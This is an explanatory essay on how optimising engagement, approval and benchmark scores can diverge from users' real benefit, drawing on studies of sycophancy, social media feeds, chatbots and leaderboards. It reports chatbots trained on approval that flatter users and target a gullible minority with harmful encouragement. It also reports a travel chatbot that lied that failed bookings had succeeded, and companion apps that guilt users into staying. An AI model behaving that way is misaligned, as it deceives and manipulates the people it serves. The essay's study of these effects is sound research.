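Checking the real outcome is one way to keep quality from falling when a system optimizes a metric. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes an experiment in which a system generated many candidate answers and kept the one that a learned checker rated highest. True performance peaked at around 512 candidates and dropped to 0.10 at 2,048. When the system instead selected answers by executing them, performance kept improving and reached 0.83. This check isn't available for personal advice, which a system can't execute.

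In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied flattery more directly, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the chatbot's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set of candidates made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

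On most of these questions the reward models scored the truthful answer higher, so flattery doesn't always raise the score the way it does in the example of the 100 chatbots. I expect worse results on questions about a user's poem or marriage, which have no answer key.

### What bonuses do to unmeasured work

Employees, unlike reward models, can see that a metric leaves something out, but their pay may give them a reason to ignore the omission. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The employee decides how to divide her attention among the tasks, and how burdensome she finds the work depends only on the total attention she gives.

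Suppose someone at the drawing app splits a 40-hour week evenly between evening reminders, which raise time spent in the app, and the eraser, which doesn't. On a flat salary, she loses nothing by working on the eraser. If the company adds a bonus that works out to $10 for each hour she spends on reminders, each hour on the eraser costs her $10. She will probably spend less time on the eraser, though she may not work any harder than before.

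Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure an employee's other tasks, the weaker the bonus for the measurable one should be. Sometimes a flat salary is best, even if the employer has a good measure and employees respond strongly to bonuses. Their example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her students the test answers to improve her own performance rating.

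Another of their remedies is to divide the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest for a flat salary. A technology firm could do this by not paying growth bonuses to the people who look for harm. But the two groups would still be changing the same product, and at Facebook the staff who proposed a fix could be overruled if it lowered the engagement score.

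Asking customers for ratings only partly fills the gap. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) points out that customers can rate only what they notice right away, not whether a mechanic fixed their brakes correctly. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's explanation of lab results has the same weakness.

The employee in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model knows that the eraser matters, but managers may lose sight of the difference between the measure and the goal. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) call this surrogation in *Lost in Translation*. A manager who wants satisfied customers, and measures satisfaction with a survey, starts to act as though the survey score were satisfaction. In two experiments, they found that surrogation was most common when pay depended on a single measure of a goal, and less common when it depended on several. Wells Fargo, an American bank, switched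 from emphasising one measure to using several after a fraud scandal, according to NC State's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*.

*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* reports that managers who help choose the strategy are less prone to surrogation, perhaps because they remember what the measure was for. Company culture may matter less. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) had 80 online participants play managers. He found more surrogation under performance pay than under fixed pay, but no difference between a controlling culture and a flexible one. An experiment this small could easily have missed a modest effect, and reading a description of a culture is very different from working in it for years.

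### The Bing bug

A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave some users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were worse. Two of the executives' main goals for Bing were its share of all searches and its revenue per search. Judging changes by short-term movements in those measures would have favored making the search engine worse.

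To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Someone who has ten sessions a month with two queries in each makes 20 queries. Poor results might raise the queries per session to 2.2, for a total of 22. But if the person gets frustrated and has only eight sessions the next month, the total drops to 17.6.

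The number of users can't show which version is better in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a fall could mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues instead recommended increasing sessions per user, because satisfied users come back more often. Bing made this metric a key part of its criterion for judging experiments.

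The drawback of sessions per user is that it hardly ever changes. Kohavi's *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* reports that the typical effect of a Bing experiment is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. Kohavi would suspect an error if an experiment showed a 2% gain. A harmful change can therefore raise revenue at once, while any loss of visits is too small or too slow to show up in the test. Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up advertisements won A/B tests at Amazon and stayed up for months before staff could show that they were hurting customers' happiness and the company's revenue.

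But a sudden rise in revenue isn't always a bad sign. In the book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi describes a new layout for ad titles that set off Bing's "revenue-too-high" alert within hours. The staff suspected a bug, but the 12% increase in revenue was real. The new layout was worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone and did no significant harm to the main measures of user experience.

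Sessions per user is close to the measure OpenAI defended for ChatGPT. It suits a search engine better than a chatbot, because people mostly use a search engine to find something and then leave. In the example of the 100 chatbots, counting return visits would solve Bing's problem, but the company would still get Q + F.

### How harmful is the flattery?

Whether users gain or lose from the top-scoring chatbot depends on c, and the theory doesn't give its value. More usage data won't reveal it either, because c affects only the users' benefit, which the company hasn't measured.

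*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on AI models for legal reasoning, proposes tracking the correlation between the score and a separate measure of true quality during training. A correlation near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards zero or below is a warning. For the 100 chatbots, the correlation between score and benefit would be about 0.32 if c were 0.5, and about −0.20 if c were 1.5. A company that measured the benefit of all 100 versions could probably tell these cases apart, since chance would typically shift the correlation by only about 0.1. But it would first have to define benefit and run field experiments to measure it.

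A single value of c may also be misleading, because flattery affects some users more than others. Suppose c is 0.5 for 99 users out of 100, who enjoy a compliment and forget it, and 20 for the hundredth, who is becoming convinced that he has a secret mission. The average is about 0.7, so the top-scoring chatbot benefits users by about 0.5 on average, but the hundredth user loses about 34.

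## Testing whether more engagement means users are better off

Researchers have tested whether engagement benefits users by asking people which posts they want to see, paying them to give up Facebook or ChatGPT, and having them confide in chatbots designed to flatter them. Most of the average effects they found are small, and a few suggest that heavier use makes people better off.

### Potato chips and salad

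*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that online platforms infer what people want from their behavior, but people often do things they would rather not do. The paper compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all of a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

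Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. Suppose Lena is looking through other people's pictures in the drawing app. After each picture there is a probability p that impulse carries her on to the next one before she has thought about it. Otherwise she decides for herself whether to stay. While she is still interested, each picture is worth v to her on average, and it costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Her interest survives each picture with probability q. After it runs out, she gains nothing more but stays until impulse lets her go. On average this gives:

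session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Lena knows roughly how her visits tend to go, and if she expects a net loss she stays away altogether. With v = 1.3, W = 1 and q = 0.9, her interest lasts for ten pictures on average. The results then depend on how hard the pictures are to put down:

| Probability that impulse carries her on (p) | Pictures viewed | Net benefit |
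|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 12 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 13 | 0 |
| 4/5 | none, because she quits | 0 |

The firm sees only the middle column. Lena's sessions get longer while she benefits less and less from them, until she deletes the app. But a session of 13 pictures can also leave her better off. Her net benefit would have been 3.9 if the firm had found pictures that held her interest for 13 views, with no impulse involved.

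Pictures that are hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. If v = 1.3 + 0.4p, Lena's benefit rises from 3 to 4 as her sessions lengthen from 10 pictures to 11, then falls to zero at about 16 pictures. If the firm maximised session length, her benefit would fall to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the firm only wants to make its users happy. The firm fails because it misreads their behaviour, so removing the advertisements wouldn't solve the problem. They also assume, optimistically, that users can always stay away when visits do them more harm than good. If that were true, people who kept coming back would be gaining at least something, which supports OpenAI's preference for counting return visits over counting minutes. Return visits still wouldn't show whether the benefit was 3.9 or 0.1. And if a notification makes Lena open the app on impulse, her return doesn't even show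 that she expects to gain.

### Asking people about their feeds, and paying them to leave

Twitter, now called X, ranked its main feed by predicted engagement but also offered a feed of the latest posts from the accounts a person followed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested which of these posts people wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each of each person's two feeds. The participants read the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

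They rated the engagement feed's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological feed's. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet from the engagement feed would get the higher rating only about 52 times in 100. They rated the engagement feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. Those tweets were much angrier and left readers feeling worse about people on the other side of politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking. An A/B test that measured time spent would have favoured that ranking without showing that users liked its political tweets less.

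The participants judged only about 20 tweets at a single point in time, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. What people say they want can also be a poor guide to what makes them better off. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by participants' own ratings, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but the re-ranking mostly removed hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about as common.

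In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) looked for lasting effects by giving consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Their political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly.

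The two studies may not conflict, because a tweet can irritate someone briefly without changing their politics. Milli and colleagues point out that the Facebook trial also couldn't measure how ranking affects what people post. If publishers write angrier posts to rank higher, people who switch to a chronological feed will still see those posts.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About six in ten would do it for less than $102. The researchers paid a random subset of this group to deactivate and used the rest as a control group.

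People who were paid to leave Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. They scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher than the control group on a measure of well-being, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also knew less about the news. After the payments ended, they used Facebook less than the control group.

Economists usually measure how much people value something by how much they would have to be paid to give it up. By that measure, participants valued Facebook highly, since roughly four in ten wanted at least $102 to give it up for a month. Yet those who gave it up reported slightly higher well-being. Participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. But expectation doesn't easily explain why those who gave up Facebook kept using it less after the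 payments ended.

Self-control is a more likely reason. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave about 2,000 American smartphone users an app that could limit their future screen time. Many chose to set limits, which would be pointless for someone who expected to stop when they wanted to. The researchers also paid some participants to cut back, and their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. The researchers fitted a model of habit and self-control to these responses and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. By that estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on social media would prefer about 41 minutes. That person still wants to spend most of the hour there, so the estimate doesn't support treating all engagement as addiction.

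### Training chatbots on engagement and approval

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company made its bots more engaging. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a reply, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring of several candidates, usually four. In A/B tests, this method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%.

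The company also tried another sign of engagement. Users could press a button to get a different reply, so the researchers trained a version to predict which replies people would accept without pressing it. They compared the versions over 30 days with a chatbot that had no such selection:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
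| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users would normally be active on day 30, the best version would keep about 13%. The version that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so even choosing between two measures of engagement can lead to different products. Users may well have left sooner when the bot prolonged conversations with replies they didn't much like.

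Irvine and colleagues assumed that users who talk longer and return more often are enjoying themselves. They measured nothing about users' lives outside the app.

Training on users' approval may also produce a chatbot that harms only a few of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one set-up, these users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft, and only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging them to give in. The chatbot gave sensible advice before training. Afterwards it encouraged those 2% while still advising the rest properly, and its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no different from before.

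The researchers tried to prevent such behaviour by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some cases. In a travel-booking set-up, the chatbot had learned to say that a failed booking had gone through, because users disliked hearing about errors. With the filter, it stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of the trip.

The users in these experiments were simulated. In the main version, their descriptions hinted at how gullible they were, although the chatbot still learned to target the gullible ones when the researchers removed those hints. Real users may reveal less about themselves and approve of harmful replies less reliably. The experiments are good evidence that training on approval can produce this kind of targeting, but they can't show how often it happens in products people use.

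### Advice that people like too much

Real people do seem to reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agreeable version treated whatever the person had done as reasonable, and endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do. The other treated the person's actions as unreasonable.

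People who talked to the agreeable version were more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. Yet Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper that these people rated its replies 9% higher for quality, and that their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher.

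Nobody checked who had been right in these conflicts, and some people probably had nothing to apologise for. The researchers ran two more experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where online readers had judged their side to be in the wrong, and the agreeable advice again made people less willing to make amends. But all three experiments compared an AI that took the user's side with one that took the other side, so the disagreeable replies could account for part of the difference. Most people would not choose a chatbot that always finds fault with them.

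In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The neutral chatbot laid out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. People found the sycophantic chatbot more understanding and helpful than the neutral one. But its users were less satisfied with their contact with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. They spent just as much time with others, and their mood was no different.

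A gap of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They had also chosen topics on which flattery could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship. In a separate study of 1,099 people, participants didn't blame the other person more after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after a neutral conversation. This is consistent with the suspicion that Cheng and colleagues' result is partly due to their disagreeable chatbot, although the two teams asked different questions.

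Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels. About 55% chose the sycophantic chatbot as the one they most wanted to continue with, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. This supports the assumption, in the example of the 100 chatbots, that flattery brings people back.

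People can also find a chatbot less engaging over time and still become attached to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a relationship with the user and others avoid one. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

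Attachment, by contrast, increased. People with a relationship-seeking chatbot felt sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points, and the gap widened over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but their psychosocial health had not improved. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, so it may partly reflect that they were about to lose the chatbot. The study fixed how often they talked, so it couldn't show whether they would have come back unprompted.

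A one-day A/B test would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the friendlier chatbot. A month-long retention test might also have favoured it, if people keep returning to a chatbot they are attached to even when they enjoy it less.

### A month with ChatGPT, or two weeks without it

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether heavy users of a chatbot end up lonelier. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to different kinds of topic. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot.

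The researchers hadn't randomly assigned how much time people spent, though. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone who lost a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. On average, loneliness fell slightly over the month, but because every participant used a chatbot, the study can't show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused the drop.

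In some of the randomized comparisons, people did better with the more engaging product. Those assigned the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned text. Among people who used it for the same amount of time, those with the expressive voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than those with text. This comparison excludes any effect of the extra minutes, but it does not support the idea that whatever makes a chatbot more engaging also makes its users lonelier.

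Randomly assigning people to stop using chatbots avoids the bias that arises when people choose how much to use them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned participants to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the main services.

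Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That group also met more people in person, without working noticeably less. Two weeks after the study, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. But the researchers found no significant change in emotional state or broader well-being.

The effect on loneliness is about as large as the effect of leaving Facebook on well-being, and the evidence has similar weaknesses. People knew whether they had given up AI, and anyone who needed more than $40 a week couldn't take part. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the loneliest people in the two-week group had been especially likely to drop out, the study would exaggerate the benefit. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the uneven dropout, but adjusting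 can't fully replace the missing answers.

In Zhao and colleagues' study, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but those who spent more minutes a day with AI didn't. The result for daily minutes seems at odds with Fang and colleagues' finding that heavy users were lonelier. Perhaps lonely people talk to chatbots more, or perhaps minutes matter more in personal conversations than in the work tasks for which most of Zhao and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT. Either way, a firm shouldn't assume that its heaviest users are the ones it harms.

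Sustained use of companion apps may make people worse off, but the evidence is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran two surveys, about a year apart, of users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with others. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the study did not randomly assign people to use the app.

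A chatbot can also be popular and good for people. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app. Participants had to use it twice a week but used it on about three and a half days a week on average. By the end, their reported positive emotion was 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control group's. That is roughly three times the effect that giving up ChatGPT had on loneliness, although the two studies measured different things. Flourish may be like the salad in Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison, since its makers designed it to improve well-being and people used it more than they had to.

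### Waiting for the long-term result

Some harms to users eventually hurt the business too, and a patient firm can avoid both. Google demonstrated this with advertisements on its search pages. Adding more advertisements raises revenue immediately, but people who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) developed a way to measure this learning in *Focusing on the Long-term*.

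Suppose Google shows one group of users many advertisements for several months and another group few, then shows both groups the same advertisements. If the first group now clicks 3% less often, the difference must come from what its members learned earlier. Hohnhold and colleagues used such tests to build a model that predicts the long-term effect from early measurements. The results helped persuade Google to halve the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages.

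Facebook's analysts described a similar reversal in *Notifications: why less is more* (2022). They sent some users far fewer notifications, keeping only those likely to matter most. Visits fell at first, so a short A/B test would have made the change look like a failure. Over the following months, these users returned more on their own, and after about a year they were using the app more than before. They were also more satisfied with their notifications.

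In both cases people could tell that something was annoying them and could easily react. They ignored the advertisements or stopped responding to the notifications, and the firm could see the result by waiting. Chai's users may have reacted similarly to bots that prolonged conversations with replies they disliked.

Flattery is harder to notice. Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that people described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair just as often as the disagreeable one. A man who never apologises to his sister because a chatbot took his side may lose touch with her and never connect this to the chatbot. He has no reason to stop using it and may even use it more, so a firm could still count him as a success after a five-year test.

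Longer tests are also poor at detecting harm to people who can't stop using a product. If a product harms 2% of its users by making them dependent on it, those people will be among the last to leave. Longer tests therefore work best for detecting widespread annoyances, and a firm needs another measure for harm that is rare or that users don't notice. It could ask users about their sleep or friendships, or ask their families.

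### How far results from feeds apply to chatbots

The findings on self-control probably apply quite well to companion apps, because a companion, like a feed, always has more to offer, and some makers discourage people from leaving. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six companion apps, in which five responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty. These tactics increased engagement, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model they raise the chance that someone stays on impulse. But something that is hard to give up isn't necessarily harmful. The same review describes a three-week trial with 183 people in which word games proved more habit-forming than an AI companion.

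The results on political anger are a poorer guide to chatbots. A feed selects from posts that people wrote for an audience, often to win attention or votes. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so there is no crowd to provoke. But a chatbot can write something new for each person, which makes it easier to tell a vulnerable user exactly what he wants to hear. Its replies are also harder to study because they are usually private, whereas researchers could collect tweets and ask people about them.

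Work assistants such as ChatGPT differ most from a feed, because finishing a task such as fixing a spreadsheet creates little urge to do another. About 84% of the participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. Yet the participants became less lonely when they stopped using it. Some asked relatives for recipes or went to colleagues for ideas, as they might have done before ChatGPT existed.

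None of them needed a self-control problem for this to happen. On any given evening, asking ChatGPT for a recipe may be quicker than phoning your mother, and you could sincerely say you preferred it. Asking people which posts they wanted revealed a problem with Twitter's political tweets. Asking them which answers they wanted would probably miss this problem, because the loss comes from all the phone calls they no longer make.

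## Reading benchmark scores and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and most benchmarks need no users. A firm can run one before it releases a model, and anyone can compare the score with a rival's. By contrast, finding out whether a chatbot leaves people lonelier takes hundreds of volunteers and several weeks.

### How a test becomes a sales figure

A benchmark's makers write the tasks and decide what counts as success. Someone then runs a model on each task, usually inside a harness, the software that passes the model its instructions, lets it use tools and stores its notes. A person, a program or another model grades the results, and the score is normally an average.

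The grading rule can change both a model's result and its ranking. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 professional tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them but scores 77.4%, presumably because the score gives credit for partly finished work. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passes one more task than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Astra has the higher score.

The harness can affect a score even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar environments in which a model has to work out the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its opening lines. The figure is accurate, but customers whose software discards the reasoning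 may get much worse results.

Benchmark scores work as a growth metric because few customers can try every model for a month, and investors have even less information. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, appeared within the hour, with "record-high benchmarks" and a price cut in the headline. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, also lists prices along with a long table of scores. The table includes a test of business workflows that Gemini 4 Carbon won, so Anthropic didn't simply drop the rows it lost. But according to a footnote, each lab's scores on one cybersecurity benchmark come from different tasks, so the 76.3% for Anthropic's model and the 61% listed beside it for OpenAI's are not results on the same test.

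### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's 100 questions without having seen the answers, but its training data included a web page with 20 of the questions and their answers. It gets those 20 right from memory and solves 60% of the other 80, for a score of 68%. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train models on much of the web.

A benchmark can also mark correct answers as wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix bugs in real software, and automated tests check the fixes. OpenAI helped create the benchmark and later dropped it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working fixes.

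If those tests rejected every working repair, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A firm that kept trying to gain the remaining points would have been rewarding models for guessing what a faulty test required, or for having seen the answer.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that started in 2023, makes leaked answers less of a problem because visitors ask their own questions. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that allows for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale for such scores, ignoring ties:

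chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

Voters can judge only what they notice, so they may prefer a friendlier or more neatly formatted answer to a more accurate one. Their votes probably reflect both usefulness and flattery, as return visits did in the example of the 100 chatbots.

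*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million Chatbot Arena contests involving 243 models. It found that some firms tested many unreleased versions under disguised names and then published only one. It traced 27 such versions tested between January and March 2025 to Meta, which released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards, and 10 to Google. It found none from academic labs.

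Choosing the best of several versions can raise a score through luck alone. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points. With that margin, the top score among 27 identical copies would average about 22 points above their true level.

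A firm that tests several versions benefits from more than luck, because the versions usually differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two variants of a larger model that had seemed about equally good in internal tests. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two identical copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores are consistent with equal quality. It said that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that large labs entered more because they built more. It also argued that the effect of luck shrinks as new visitors vote, and put it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena objected that the much larger gains in the paper's simulation depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed between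 versions.

LMArena is right that new votes correct for luck, but a firm gets most of its publicity in launch week, when there are few new votes. LMArena also argued that any lasting gain must come from a better model, and that helping firms find their best version is good. That is true only to the extent that voters prefer better models. If voters like flattery, choosing their favourite of 27 versions also selects for flattery, and more votes won't correct for that.

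Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena did not address incentives in its first reply. A firm that can quietly withdraw its weaker versions has a reason to enter dozens, and the public never learns how those versions performed. LMArena later promised that if a firm had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of perhaps three versions at a time. Several of them disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

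They also warned that the version of a model on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use. In the best-known case, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation and released a different one.

Firms can also train their models to suit the Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. They then trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. Increasing the Arena share from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on other tasks.

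LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues note that the two rankings have a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation comes from models built in the usual way, and it might well not hold for a model trained to do well on one of the tests. The experiment is better evidence that a model can learn a particular test than that any firm rose in the Arena rankings this way.

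### Ninety per cent, eight times running

A benchmark score may not show how dependable a model is, even if the benchmark has no leaks or faulty tests. For example, two AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, might each handle a shop's refund requests correctly 90% of the time. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every request, while Agent B always handles nine of ten equally common kinds of request correctly and always fails on the tenth.

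| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Same request succeeds at least once in eight attempts | almost 100% | 90% |
| Same request succeeds eight times running | 43% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9 raised to the eighth power. The shop can learn to send the tenth kind of request to a person, but it can't predict which of agent A's refunds will go wrong. A firm advertising agent A could quote the figure in the middle row, and it would be accurate.

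Real agents usually fall between the two. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. If it attempted each task three times, the task it never solved accounts for three of the five failures, and the other two fell on one or two other tasks, so it solved 18 or 19 tasks every time. If its failures had been spread at random, as agent A's are, it would have been expected to solve only about 16 tasks every time.

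*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 0.64 and agent B would score 1. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

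Consistency is one part of a set of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of airline customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made the agents' tools fail at random. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

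Over those two years the models became much more accurate, but overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. Most agents coped well when a tool broke, but many still did worse when the same request was reworded. Rewording is the bigger problem for a shop, since customers rarely phrase a complaint the same way twice. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

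Recent models got better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on the research tasks they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. A model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check.

Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark, and other harnesses might produce more consistent agents. Their results don't cover models released since mid-2026, so they don't show how consistent GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2 is.

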